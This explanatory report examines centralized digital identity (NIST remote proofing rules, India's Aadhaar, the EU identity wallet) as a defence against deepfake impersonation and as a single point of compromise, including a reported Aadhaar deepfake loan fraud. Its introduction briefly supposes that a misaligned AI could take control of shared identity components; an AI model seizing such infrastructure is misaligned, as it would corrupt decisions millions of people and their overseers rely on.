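# Centralized digital identity as a defence against AI impersonation and as a single point of compromise

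## How identity is checked at a distance and how AI impersonation defeats it

Digital identity is the set of records, credentials and checks that people use to show an organisation who they are over a network. Banks rely on it to open accounts, and public agencies rely on it to pay benefits. Until recently, the designers of these checks could assume that a convincing forgery took skill and time, and that a moving face on camera belonged to somebody sitting in front of it. Deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio that imitate a real person, have weakened both assumptions. Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday (2026) argue in *The End of Trust* that fraudsters used to have to choose between spending weeks researching one careful target and sending crude scams to millions of people. They argue that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, remove this trade-off because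 the cost of each additional tailored deception falls towards zero. Theirs is a position paper that mostly argues about costs rather than measuring them.

Governments and companies promote stronger digital identity as the remedy for AI impersonation. India's Aadhaar is a national biometric register that covers more than a billion people. The European Union's Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app for state-certified credentials. World ID, a private scheme, scans irises and issues a personhood credential, which proves that its holder is a human with only one such credential, without revealing the holder's identity. Critics object that such schemes concentrate risk. If millions of identity decisions pass through the same automated components, whoever controls those components controls the decisions. Critics think this could include a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users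 did not intend. Both the promise and the objection depend on how an ordinary identity check works.

### Opening an account

A customer, Ruth, opens a bank account from her phone with an American driving licence. A state department of motor vehicles is the licence's issuer, the body that creates and signs an identity credential. The bank is a relying party, which means it accepts an identity system's result. Often a specialist company between the two does the checking. Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* that digital versions of legal identity commonly involve government agencies, the vendors those agencies approve and consumer technology firms, and that standards do not cover every connection between them.

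The first stage is identity proofing, which means establishing, before anyone issues a credential, that the applicant is the person she claims to be. In the United States the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the reference standard, SP 800-63, and brought out the fourth revision, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. It writes the standard first of all for federal agencies, though private identity companies build to it as well. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide proofing into three steps:

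1. *Resolution.* The company collects enough information to single out one person. Ruth photographs her licence and types in her name, date of birth, address and a government number.
2. *Validation.* Software inspects the photograph of the licence for signs of tampering. It then compares the details with an authoritative source, such as the motor-vehicle department's own file, or with a regulated source whose data trace back to one.
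3. *Verification.* Ruth takes a selfie, and software compares it with the portrait on the licence.

Face comparison is one of the methods NIST allows for the last step. At the two lower of its three assurance levels, the company may instead send a code to Ruth's postal address or telephone. NIST now bars the company from verifying her at any level by quizzing her on facts that only she should know. At the top level, she must appear on site before a trained agent, who also collects a biometric.

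In what NIST calls remote unattended proofing, software alone decides whether Ruth passes. A company can also put a trained agent on a video call, or offer a "trusted referee" who has authority to judge unusual cases, such as an applicant whose name has changed since their licence was issued.

All of them take the licence on trust. The company assumes that the motor-vehicle department gave it to the right woman, and the department relied on older papers. In a conference talk reported in SC Media's *RSAC 2025* (2025), Caleb Sima of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, traced the American chain back to birth certificates and Social Security numbers, neither of which was designed to prove identity. Thieves have stolen millions of Social Security numbers, and in many states any doctor or registered midwife can have a birth certificate issued. Sima's talk was a polemic for reform, but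 any proofing process does end at a trust anchor, which is the key, list or database treated as true in all the system's other checks. The anchor for Ruth's selfie is the portrait in the department's file. If somebody swapped that portrait, a perfect face match would confirm the wrong person.

### Matching one face, matching a million

Comparing Ruth's selfie with her licence is one-to-one matching. Software turns each face into a list of numbers, computes how similar the two lists are, and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A stricter threshold accepts fewer strangers (false matches) but rejects more genuine applicants (false non-matches). For identity proofing, NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100.

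One-to-many matching compares a new face with every face on file. Its main use is deduplication, which checks each new enrolment against all existing ones so that nobody enrols twice. A false match is much more likely than in one-to-one matching because each search makes many comparisons. Let *f* be the chance that a single comparison wrongly matches two strangers and *N* the number of records. If the comparisons are independent, which is a simplification, the chance of at least one false hit in a search is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With *f* at one in 10,000, a search through 10,000 records produces at least one false hit 63 per cent of the time, and a search through a million produces about a hundred. NIST permits a false hit in no more than one search per 1,000. Meeting that limit with a million records requires a false-match rate of roughly one in a billion per comparison. Because the risk depends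 on the number of records, NIST requires companies to test on a collection at least 90 per cent as large as the one they will use.

Even a system that meets the limit would flag about a thousand innocent people for every million it enrolled. NIST therefore requires a person to review the result of such a search before a company refuses an enrolment because of it, since the apparent duplicate may be a twin. No equivalent rule covers wrongful acceptance, so in an unattended session an impostor who passes the automated checks can get an account without human review.

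Neither kind of matching defends against deliberate imitation. The one-in-10,000 figure applies to what testers call a zero-effort impostor, a stranger who presents his own face. A good deepfake of Ruth should match her, and the better the software is at recognising her, the more reliably it will accept a good likeness. Identity companies therefore add a liveness check, which tests whether a face, finger or voice comes from a living person present at that moment. Some versions analyse the image passively, while others ask the applicant to do something, such as turn her head. For remote proofing, NIST requires a liveness check that lets through fewer than 7 per cent of impostors' fakes in a standard laboratory test. That percentage applies only to the fakes the laboratory tried, and a forger may use others.

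### Deepfakes in front of the camera and behind it

A deepfake can enter Ruth's selfie step at two places. In a presentation attack, the impostor shows a fake, such as a mask or a video on a screen, to a camera that is working normally. Liveness checks were developed to detect this kind of attack, and they can use the physical differences between skin and a screen or mask.

In an injection attack, the impostor feeds fake images into the software in place of the camera's signal. The camera doesn't film a screen or mask, so there is no screen edge or mask seam to detect. Remote proofing is vulnerable to this attack because the applicant supplies the device and the company sees only the data it sends. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the typical case, a deepfake video that impersonates the person pictured on a stolen driving licence.

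NIST lists controls against injected and forged media among the main changes from the previous revision. Companies that proof people remotely must:

- use technical controls that raise confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media, for instance by detecting a virtual camera or an emulated phone;
- analyse everything the applicant submits for traces of forgery, with algorithms that they have tested on real and forged samples;
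- exchange data only over authenticated, protected channels.

When an agent talks to the applicant by video, the company must also train the agent to notice signs of manipulation and must build unpredictable requests into the session, such as asking the applicant to pass an object in front of her face. Other measures are only recommended, including authenticating the camera, searching for the signatures of known deepfake tools, and having people review the algorithms' decisions.

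NIST describes every type of remote proofing as vulnerable in some way, including video calls with a human agent, and acknowledges that live capture and liveness checks together do not deal with all possible cases. Its error-rate requirements reflect these limits, since it sets a maximum for the older checks but none for detecting forged media.

| Automated check in remote proofing | Limit on errors in SP 800-63-4 |
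|---|---|
| Inspection of the identity document | Accepts at most 10% of forged documents and rejects at most 10% of genuine ones |
| One-to-one match | At most 1 false match in 10,000 and 1 false non-match in 100 |
| One-to-many search | A false hit in at most 1 search in 1,000 |
| Liveness check | Accepts fewer than 7% of impostors' test fakes |
| Detection of injected or forged media | No limit; the company must test, record how often it misses forgeries, and tell relying parties if they ask |

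Setting no limit is defensible while forgeries change from month to month, because any figure would be based on last year's tools. But without a limit, two companies can both comply even if one misses far more deepfakes than the other, and a bank will not learn of the difference unless it asks.

Zafar and colleagues go further and argue that defenders cannot win at detection, because every improvement in generation removes some of the traces that detectors look for. That seems right for software that has to judge a video on its appearance alone. It is less clearly right for sensor authentication, which NIST recommends but does not require. Sensor authentication checks where the video came from, so it would work equally well if the fake were flawless. Its difficulties are practical, because the company has to trust the phone's maker and decide what to do with applicants whose phones cannot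 produce a signed record of their hardware.

### A face and a key

If Ruth passes, the company opens an identity account for her, sends a notice to an address it has validated, and binds an authenticator to the account, recording that a particular device or secret now identifies her. On a modern phone, the authenticator is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key *k* stays in the phone, and the company stores the public key *K*. The company's software also decides this step, and it assumes without checking that the phone in the session belongs to the person it has just proofed. If an impostor passed instead, the account holds the impostor's public key, and every later signature will be mathematically valid but made by the impostor. The notice to the validated address is the real Ruth's main chance to object.

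From then on, each use requires authentication, a check that the person present is the one who was enrolled. In the exchange NIST describes, the server sends a fresh random number *c*, at least 64 bits long. Ruth unlocks the key *k* with a fingerprint or a PIN. The phone computes a signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *c*) and returns it, and the server runs Verify(*K*, *c*, *s*), which returns true only if someone used *k* to sign *c*. An eavesdropper who records *s* cannot reuse it, because the next login uses a different *c*. WebAuthn, a web standard for such logins, also ties the key to one web address, so a counterfeit bank site cannot collect a signature that the real bank would accept.

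A deepfake can reproduce everything a camera would see of Ruth, but it fails here because none of that contains any information about *k*. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) explains why a face alone is not enough. A face is not secret, since anyone can photograph it, and matching one is probabilistic, whereas a signature check is exact. Methods for revoking a stolen biometric exist, but few products offer them. NIST therefore allows a biometric at login only together with something the user physically holds, and it rules out voice comparison entirely. It also recommends comparing the fingerprint or face on the user's own device, because a central server that does this for everybody is a more valuable target. The user then depends on the phone's manufacturer instead.

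Many people now use passkeys that a cloud provider copies between their devices. This is convenient, but it means the cloud account must be protected too. NIST accepts these synced passkeys at its middle level of assurance, but at the highest level it requires a key that software cannot copy out of the hardware. A signature shows only that somebody unlocked the phone and approved a request. It does not protect someone whom a caller has persuaded to approve a payment, or employees on a video call where nobody thinks to ask for a signature, as in the deepfaked conference used to swindle a Hong Kong firm.

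Ruth's key stops an attacker who has only her likeness from logging in to her account the normal way. He will look for moments when the system has to deal with someone who does not have a key yet or no longer has one.

### A lost phone

Ruth leaves her phone on a train and loses the private key stored on it, so she needs another way to get back into her account. NIST calls this account recovery and recognises four methods: a code she saved at enrolment, a code the company sends to an address on file, a code it sends to a friend she named in advance, and a repeat of identity proofing. For an account at the middle level, she needs two codes obtained by different methods, one code and another authenticator she still has, or a repeat of identity proofing.

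That last option can rely on the face again. If the company kept a usable biometric sample or a copy of Ruth's documents, NIST allows it to repeat only the verification step, which in practice can mean comparing a new selfie. An impostor who could not forge the signature may then ask for recovery, pass the selfie check with a deepfake and register a key on his own phone. The cryptography protects sign-in but not recovery, so the account is only as secure as the weaker of the two. Codes sent to Ruth's telephone number carry a different risk, because someone else may now control the number. NIST recommends, but does not require, that companies check during proofing whether a number has recently moved to another device.

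The usual advice is to make recovery rare. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, urged in its comments on the draft standard that companies encourage users to register several authenticators, and the guidelines recommend at least two. A stricter course is to refuse recovery. IDPro, a professional body for identity specialists, gives the example of Reddit, where a user who loses the password, the backup codes and every registered device loses the account permanently. A discussion site can accept that outcome, but a bank can hardly keep a customer's savings because she lost a phone, and a state cannot let a citizen's legal identity lapse. The more people need a credential for daily life, the easier its recovery has to be, which weakens the security of the systems that governments want everyone to use.

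In the meantime, the company has to cancel the old key. Revocation, which NIST calls invalidation, removes the link between an authenticator and an account. The company must do this promptly when Ruth asks, when it learns that the key is compromised, when she dies or is found to be a fraud, and when it decides that she no longer qualifies. It has to judge whether a request really comes from her, and NIST favours cancelling, on the ground that a stolen key that still works usually does more harm than a mistaken lock-out. That is sensible for one bank account, but it means the company can cut Ruth off on a mistaken or malicious instruction, and every relying party that trusts its records will then turn her away.

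### Outages, leaks and false answers

The attacks described so far come from outsiders who deceive a system that is working as designed. NIST treats attacks on the system itself separately. Besides impersonation, false claims and social engineering, it names a fourth category, infrastructure attacks, which target the confidentiality, availability or integrity of the provider's own data, software or staff. NIST places these outside the scope of its proofing guidance and refers readers to its general catalogue of security controls. Providers must still meet a baseline from that catalogue and take measures against collusion by their own employees. But the limits on matching and liveness errors apply to the software as a laboratory tested it, and a good test result doesn't show that the software has remained unaltered since.

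The three properties correspond to three kinds of harm, which differ in how visible they are and in who can repair them.

An outage is a loss of availability. Suppose attackers flood the identity company's servers with traffic, and Ruth and all the other customers can't log in for an afternoon. Everybody notices within minutes, and the records are unchanged when the servers come back. A component is a single point of failure if its outage stops the whole system.

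A data leak is a loss of confidentiality. When Social Security numbers were stolen in the United States, the government's records stayed correct, but knowing a number was no longer evidence of identity. The harm from a biometric leak lasts longer, because Ruth can replace a key but not her face. Woodruff and colleagues consider creating a new biometric dataset a risk in itself, and cite the iris scans that some refugee camps have used to hand out food and cash.

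The third harm is a loss of integrity. Suppose somebody alters the matching software so that it reports a match for one chosen stranger whenever he claims to be Ruth. The company issues him a credential in her name and signs it with its genuine key. The bank checks the signature, finds it valid and lets him in. Nothing has crashed, no data have gone missing, and the bank has done what it was supposed to do. If Ruth complains, she has to argue against a record that every institution regards as correct.

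A single point of compromise is a component whose corruption makes the whole system give false answers that others trust. In Ruth's case, the motor-vehicle file, the matching software, the company's signing key, the recovery procedure and the revocation records could each be one for the people who depend on them. The same component can also be a single point of failure, but the remedies differ. A second server protects against an outage, but if it runs the same altered software, it will give the same false answer. How far the damage spreads depends on how many relying parties use the component and whether they keep any evidence of their own. A corrupted matcher endangers one bank's customers if only that bank relies on the company, but if every bank, tax office and employer in a country relies on it and has given up its own checks, none of them has a separate record that could expose the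 error.

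## Aadhaar and the case for one national biometric registry

India deliberately built Aadhaar as a shared central register, with one record for each resident, against which banks, welfare offices and telephone companies check identities. The government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in January 2009 to run the register, and UIDAI gives each person a random 12-digit number. According to UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it had issued more than 1.418 billion numbers by 31 March 2025. Each number points to a record, and the holder can prove to a bank or an agency that the record is hers. Having a number does not make her a citizen or entitle her to a benefit.

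UIDAI's case starts from the fact that India had no identity document that every office trusted before 2010. Poor people without papers could not claim what the state owed them, while others drew benefits twice or under invented names. UIDAI argues that a biometric register that lists each person only once deals with both problems, because it gives proof of identity to people who have no other document and makes invented or duplicate beneficiaries "almost impossible".

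A shared register also makes identity checks cheap. A bank can send a query to UIDAI instead of buying matching software or keeping its own file of fingerprints. More than 600 organisations had sent such queries by September 2026.

The argument for Aadhaar most relevant to deepfakes is that UIDAI can improve fraud defences once for everybody. The best precedent is the response to cloned fingerprints. In many villages, agents with hand-held scanners pay out cash against an Aadhaar fingerprint, and criminals learned to copy prints. Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026), an investigation in Rajasthan, cites a Home Ministry estimate that this payment system accounted for 11 per cent of India's 1.13 million financial cyber-fraud cases in 2023. The government moved agents to scanners that test for a living finger, and UIDAI now runs a machine-learning liveness check on every fingerprint it receives.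 If each bank had kept its own system, each would have had to discover the cloning and pay for a remedy. However, the remedy came after a great deal of fraud, and a faulty update would reach every bank just as quickly.

### Enrolment

Suppose a woman named Asha enrols in Aadhaar at one of the centres that banks, post offices, state governments and Common Service Centres (kiosks that offer government services) run for UIDAI. There were 64,253 enrolment centres in March 2025. A verifier inspects her proof of identity, address and date of birth. An operator then types in her details, scans her ten fingerprints and both irises, and photographs her face. UIDAI advises her to give a mobile number, but she may leave it out.

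UIDAI makes exceptions to include everybody. Someone without documents can enrol through a parent or legal guardian who is already in the register and can document the relationship. Children under five give only a photograph and their parents' Aadhaar numbers. People who cannot give some or all of their biometrics enrol through a separate procedure.

The operator sends the file to UIDAI's data centres, where software checks it for duplicates. If no record matches, UIDAI issues a number. The number shows that Asha is not already registered under another name. Proof of her name, like proof of Ruth's, still depends on older papers and on the people who checked them.

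### How often deduplication accuses the wrong person

Suppose UIDAI's software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10^12 comparisons. Enrolling one new applicant involves 1.4 billion comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is 1.4 × 10^9 × 10^−12 = 0.0014, or about one for every 700 applicants. Ten million enrolments would produce about 14,000 false matches.

That assumed rate is close to one calculated from the makers' error rates for the iris and fingerprint scanners. Mathews made this calculation in *biometric identification*, an analysis for the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore. UIDAI had not published its matching rule, so he inferred that it required both irises and at least one finger to match, which gave a rate of about 1.2 in 10^12.

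UIDAI (2012) tested the system in use, when the register held 84 million people, and found that 0.057 per cent of new applicants falsely matched somebody else's record. Dividing that rate by 84 million gives about 6.9 false matches per 10^12 comparisons, nearly six times the rate in the specification. At that rate, a register of 1.4 billion records would produce 0.0096 false matches per enrolment, or about 96,000 for every ten million people enrolled.

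Mathews also calculated how the share of mistaken matches rises as the register grows. Among the first ten million people, he expected 50,325 matches, of which 341 would be mistakes. Among the last ten million in a population of 1.2 billion, he expected 131,050 matches, of which 81,607 would be mistakes. By that stage, an official who treated a match as evidence of cheating would usually be wrong.

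UIDAI had people review the biometric matches. Deccan Herald's *enrolment failure rate minimal* put the number of cases at about 570 per million enrolments in 2012. By the same extrapolation, it would now be about 9,600 per million, although UIDAI enrols far fewer new people than it did then because most adults already have an Aadhaar number.

The opposite error, missing a real duplicate, was much rarer, at 0.035 per cent of duplicates in the 2012 test. Going by Mathews's figures, there would be about 50,000 attempts to enrol twice among every ten million applicants, and the system would miss 17 or 18 of them. That supports UIDAI's claim about uniqueness, at least for people who don't try to disguise their fingers or eyes.

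All of this assumes that the error rate per comparison stays constant as the register grows. According to slides on Aadhaar's biometrics on NIST's website, both kinds of error can be kept low over a wide range of database sizes. For instance, UIDAI can make matching stricter and accept that a few more duplicates will get through. It has also begun to replace its deduplication software. The Ministry of Electronics & IT's *The Invisible Shield* (2026) announced new models in February 2026 but gave no error rate, so the figure of 96,000 could now be too high or too low.

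### Checks at the bank and the pension office

When Asha opens a bank account, the bank sends UIDAI her number together with a fingerprint, an iris scan, a live picture of her face or a one-time code. The request goes through an intermediary with a dedicated line to UIDAI's two data centres, one in Bengaluru and one in Manesar, near Delhi. Software compares the evidence only with the record under her number, a process called one-to-one matching, and returns a yes or no. In a variant called e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), the bank also receives identity details from her record.

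For a face check, Asha blinks at a phone camera, and the software compares her face with her photo in the register, which may date from the day she enrolled.

UIDAI sends the one-time code to the mobile number in Asha's record, and she types it in. Like the recovery codes sent to Ruth's telephone, it shows only that somebody can read messages sent to that number. The mobile number is optional on the enrolment form, yet it is one of the most powerful entries in the record, because whoever changes it receives Asha's codes in her place.

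Face checks have grown fastest. Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication hits all time high of 19.36 Cr transactions* reports 193.6 million face authentications in July 2025, up from 57.7 million in July 2024. UIDAI has encouraged the change partly because years of manual work wear down fingerprints and partly because a phone costs less than a scanner.

Rajasthan requires pensioners to prove once a year that they are alive, usually with a fingerprint or face scan, and these checks can fail. The Pulitzer Center's reporter watched activists try to verify Ghisi Devi, a bedridden woman of about 90 whose fingers are too bent for a scanner and who has no phone linked to her record. She is hard of hearing and could not follow the instruction to blink. The software accepted her only after her grandson carried her into the sunlight. Her pension is 1,500 rupees a month, well under $20.

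Between January and April 2025, the department that pays these pensions and some other benefits recorded 5.92 million Aadhaar transactions. Only 76 per cent of fingerprint requests and 69 per cent of face requests succeeded. Officials pointed out that one person may account for several failures, so the system must have turned away a smaller share of people for good, but they conceded that residents often need repeated attempts. Early slides on NIST's website had estimated that, for 98.2 per cent of the population, scanners would wrongly reject fewer than 2.5 per cent of attempts with one finger and fewer than 1 per cent with two.

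One-time codes worked best for honest people and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, but the department would not rely on them because they gave the weakest evidence that a pensioner was alive. Relatives could use a dead pensioner's phone to go on collecting her money.

India's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the state may not deny anyone a service for lack of an Aadhaar number. The Pulitzer Center found that a failed check can still stop a payment. Gudiya Kumari, who uses a wheelchair, lost her disability pension in 2022 and had failed to get a number after three years of trying. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, who dissented in 2018, warned that even a small error rate would affect tens of millions of people in a population of India's size. His objection applies to any compulsory system, but a single register makes the problem worse because the same failed match can cut someone off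 from her pension, food ration and bank account, with no other system to confirm her identity.

### Where machine learning decides

UIDAI began using machine learning in 2019. Business Today's *'AI has industrialised deception'* (2026) reports a talk in which Barada Prasad Sabut, UIDAI's head of engineering, described its current uses. Besides the liveness check on fingerprints, UIDAI uses models to detect fraud in the capture of fingers, faces and irises. When an attempt looks suspicious, the system can phone the resident to ask whether the request is genuine. Sabut acknowledged that some groups still cannot fully use face authentication.

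UIDAI is also moving deduplication to new models for fingerprints, faces and irises, which it developed with the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad and runs on its own Nvidia hardware. In February 2026 the ministry said that several states had completed the change and that the rest would follow in the coming months. The platform also reads the documents that applicants submit and compares them with the originals in DigiLocker, the government's online document store.

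In 2012 UIDAI used matching software from three suppliers and said this lowered costs and improved accuracy. If the in-house models replace all three, UIDAI will depend less on outside companies, but it will no longer be able to notice when one supplier's software disagrees with another's.

People can still review doubtful enrolments, but there are too many everyday authentications for them to review. UIDAI handled an average of 96 million authentications a day in the financial year to March 2025, with a peak of 132 million. Mishra, its chairman, put the figure at about 100 million in September 2026 and said that UIDAI was preparing for 250 to 300 million. At 100 million a day, or more than 1,100 a second, a software update that wrongly rejected one request in a thousand would turn away 100,000 a day.

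Some of the future growth may come from AI agents. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'*, reports that UIDAI is preparing for people to let agents authenticate on their behalf. Such a check would have to establish what the person had authorised, which face matching cannot do.

### The Ahmedabad case

On 29 April 2026, police in Ahmedabad, the largest city in Gujarat, announced the arrest of four men for taking over a businessman's Aadhaar record. The fullest account is Gujarat Samachar's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested* (2026), which draws on the formal complaint. The police allege the following sequence:

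1. *Data.* The men obtained the businessman's Aadhaar number and a photograph of him.
2. *Access.* Operators at Common Service Centres supplied an update kit, the equipment with which authorised staff change Aadhaar records, in return for a commission on each transaction.
3. *Deepfake.* The men turned the photograph into a video in which his face moved and blinked. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* reports that they used the consumer AI services Gemini and Meta AI, and played the video on a screen in front of the camera.
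4. *Phone number.* They replaced the mobile number in his record with one of their own, and UIDAI's one-time codes began to reach them.
5. *Documents.* With the codes they opened his DigiLocker account and took copies of his papers.
6. *Money.* They applied to several banks and online lenders in his name. Republic World's *Google Gemini Misused in AI Deepfake Loan Scam* reports that they succeeded in opening one account, at Jio Payments Bank, and used it to take a loan of 25,000 rupees, less than $300.

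The businessman went to the police two days after noticing that his codes had stopped arriving, according to *Ahmedabad Cyber Police Arrest Four Accused of Aadhaar-based Fraud of Rs 25,000* (LatestLY, 2026), a news-agency report of the police briefing.

In most accounts, the deepfake defeated the face check that protects changes to the record. But Deputy Commissioner Lavina Sinha said at the briefing that the men changed the number first, then took the documents, and only afterwards made the video to pass a biometric check for the bank account. If the first version is right, a video made from one photograph with consumer software beat the national system's own liveness test. If Sinha is right, a dishonest person with an update kit could take over the record without a deepfake, and better deepfake detection at UIDAI would not have prevented it.

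In either version, the men changed one entry through a channel meant for such changes, without breaking into a data centre or defeating any encryption. The rest of the fraud worked because other institutions trusted that entry. DigiLocker released genuine documents, which would pass an inspection. The sum in this case was small, but Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) reports that investigators believe the group made 1 to 1.5 million rupees a year by such methods. It also reports that the authorities had warned the Aadhaar department of "serious loopholes".

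In October 2026 Delhi police arrested two men who had allegedly held fake health camps to collect villagers' Aadhaar details and biometrics. Rediff's *Fake Health Camps Used For Aadhaar-eSIM Cyber Fraud* (2026) reports that the data was used to activate more than 3,000 e-SIMs (digital SIM cards), which police connected to frauds worth 26.4 million rupees. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not have flagged the fingerprints, because they were real.

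### Countermeasures and biometric locking

UIDAI knew about the problem with its agents before the Ahmedabad arrests. Mishra wrote in the 2024–25 annual report that reports of overcharging and fraud by enrolment agents had troubled the authority. It planned to open many more Aadhaar Seva Kendras (dedicated service centres), which it hoped would reduce both. Tighter control of the people who hold the kits addresses the part of the Ahmedabad scheme that every account agrees on.

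UIDAI has also introduced a phone app that lets holders share only the details a check requires. Mishra expects it to replace paper copies of Aadhaar cards, which he called the form most vulnerable to fraud. Replacing them would cut off one source of Aadhaar numbers but would do little to limit the supply of photographs, which people publish themselves.

In June 2026 the Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre issued an advisory on deepfakes. According to *MHA's Deepfake Alert Signals New Front In India's Battle Against Cyber Fraud* (Debroy, 2026), the centre expects a fraudster to begin by arranging a video call, such as a job interview or a meeting through a dating site, and asking the victim to look at the screen, blink, turn her head and speak. Liveness checks require the same actions, so a recording of the call is ideal material for a deepfake that can pass one. The centre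 told financial companies to add deepfake detection when they take on customers and to stop relying on a single biometric. It advised citizens to lock their biometrics and to treat a sudden loss of mobile service as a possible sign that someone had taken over their number.

Biometric locking is the strongest of these measures that citizens control. Asha can use an app or UIDAI's website to block fingerprint, iris and face authentication on her record. While the lock is on, UIDAI refuses these requests without checking for a match, so a deepfake fails however good it is. The lock would also stop someone who had copied her fingerprint at a fake health camp.

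The lock has two weaknesses. First, Asha has to lift it whenever she needs a biometric check, so it suits a businessman who rarely uses one better than a labourer who draws rations with her fingerprint. Ghisi Devi, with no linked phone, could hardly lift it at all. Second, if a code sent to the linked mobile number is enough to lift the lock, an insider who can change the number can unlock it too. UIDAI's voice calls have the same weakness, since they help only if they reach the real Asha. Both measures would be safer if UIDAI delayed any change of number for a few days and sent a warning to the old one. The Ahmedabad victim, who had to work out what had happened from silence, would have known at once if he had received such a warning.

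### Face checks on the banks' own servers

On 9 September 2026 UIDAI released a software development kit that lets banks build Aadhaar face authentication into their own phone apps. Previously, customers also needed a separate UIDAI app, which ran in the background. The kit includes machine-learning liveness and anti-spoofing checks, and comes with a test environment where banks can simulate spoofing attempts.

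Mishra presented the change as a security measure. In The Indian Express' *UIDAI rolls out face authentication software to ease digital onboarding* (2026), he explained that UIDAI wants to serve Indians abroad, but that accepting requests from outside the country would expose a system that already faces hundreds of attacks a day. His solution is to let a bank run authentication on its own server, so that the bank secures its own process and a breach there does not spread to UIDAI. The passages of the ministry's press release quoted in Mint's *Aadhaar face authentication gets easier* (2026) describe a narrower change, in which the face check moves from UIDAI's app into the bank's, and this implies different risks.

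If Mishra's description is right, the arrangement protects UIDAI's central systems by giving attackers fewer routes into them, and an outage there would not necessarily stop every bank. An intruder who corrupts the matching software at one bank can produce false results only for that bank's customers.

Letting organisations compare faces themselves spreads several risks beyond UIDAI. Some of the 600 or more organisations that use Aadhaar will guard their servers less well than UIDAI does. A bank that compares faces also needs a reference to compare them with. If UIDAI supplies it, copies of data that people cannot change will accumulate in many places. A signed reference on the customer's own phone would avoid this, provided that the bank checked the signature and kept no copy. UIDAI may also see fewer fraud attempts. If a fraudster tries the same deepfake at ten banks, a central log would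 show all ten attempts, while each bank's log would show only one.

Local checking also does nothing about a false record, because a bank that takes its reference from the register copies any error in it.

The 600 installations of the same kit are not independent checks, because a deepfake that passes the kit's liveness test at one bank is likely to pass it at the others. The kit is therefore a source of common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly separate systems. Repairs would also take longer than before, because UIDAI could correct software on its own servers for everyone at once, whereas a correction to the kit protects a bank's customers only after the bank adds it to a new version of its app and the customers install that version.

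## The EU wallet and the case for state-certified credentials on the phone

A bank that accepts the European Digital Identity Wallet receives credentials from the customer's phone and checks the signatures on them, whereas a bank that uses Aadhaar queries one central register. Each of the EU's 27 member states certifies the identity of its own people, and no European office takes part in the transaction.

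The wallet's legal basis is Regulation (EU) 2024/1183, or eIDAS 2.0, which amends a 2014 law on electronic identification. The Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), a guide for businesses, sets out the main duties. Every member state must make at least one wallet available by 24 December 2026, whether by providing it, commissioning it or recognising a private one. Certain private companies must accept wallets by 24 December 2027. Use is voluntary, and the law forbids disadvantaging people who decline. States must establish each user's identity at assurance level "high", the strictest of three in EU law.

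The European Commission adds binding technical rules through implementing acts. It draws them from the *European Digital Identity Wallet Architecture and Reference Framework* (2025), a design document it keeps revising with national experts. The framework itself has no legal force. By August 2026 it had reached version 3.0.0.

### The Commission's case

The European Commission promises citizens full control of the data they share. They can prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without giving a name. According to the Commission's page on the scheme, their documents stay on the phone. Bundesdruckerei, Germany's federal printer, says there is no central database to attack.

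The Commission's examples also show how the wallet could help against deepfakes. As Mediapool's *България и още две държави в ЕС няма да изпълнят крайния срок* describes them, a customer who rents a car or opens a bank account scans a code, sees what the company wants to know, and approves the request, instead of emailing a photo of her identity card. The phone then signs a challenge from the company, as Ruth's did when she logged in to her bank, so a deepfake of the customer doesn't help an impostor at this step. Companies would also collect fewer pictures of identity cards for impostors to steal and animate.

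A wallet has advantages over a central login service too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Digital Identity Wallets* (2025) points out that a central provider sees every transaction and holds everybody's credentials in one place. With a wallet, the issuer creates and revokes credentials but doesn't take part each time someone uses one.

A state must still verify a user's identity before it issues credentials to her wallet, and again if she loses her phone. Deepfakes therefore remain a threat wherever it does this by remote video. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe's rollout picture remains uneven* reports that in September 2026 suppliers of remote checks were paying for tests against a European standard on injection attacks.

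### From the issuer to the bank

Suppose Elena, who lives in Italy, opens an account with a Danish bank. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (Rufini and Visconti, 2026) describes the issuing side of the process, and the preprint *Who Assures the Verifier?* (Sokolov, 2026) describes the bank's side.

1. *Activation.* Elena installs the app. The wallet provider, an organisation that Italy has authorised or recognised, checks that the app is genuine and that certified secure hardware will protect her keys. The hardware creates a key pair and keeps the private key. The provider signs a key attestation, a statement that the key really is in such hardware.
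2. *Issue.* The Italian issuer of identity data establishes who Elena is and checks the attestation. It then signs a credential that contains her name, date of birth and other attributes together with her public key.
3. *Registration.* The bank has already registered in Denmark and declared which data it intends to request.
4. *Request.* The bank sends a fresh challenge and certificates that show who it is and what it registered. The wallet compares the request with the registration and warns Elena if they differ.
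5. *Presentation.* Elena approves. Her hardware signs the challenge, and the wallet sends this signature with the credential and the attributes she agreed to reveal.
6. *Verification.* The bank checks the Italian issuer's signature against a trusted list, which names the issuers that relying parties may believe. It checks Elena's signature on the challenge and looks up whether the issuer has revoked the credential.

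The bank does not need to download every list for each customer. GovStack's *Architecture Considerations for the Wallet* explains that software normally uses keys derived from the lists. To show which credentials have been revoked, the issuer publishes either a list of cancelled credentials or, under the alternative defined in *ANNEX 1* of the framework, the status of all valid ones.

The framework requires the bank to validate the issuer's signature but only recommends ("should") that it check Elena's signature and the credential's status. Sokolov notes that a relying party may depart from the status rule after a risk analysis. Rufini and Visconti note that a relying party that skips the device signature would accept a credential from anyone with a copy, and so lose the main protection against impersonation.

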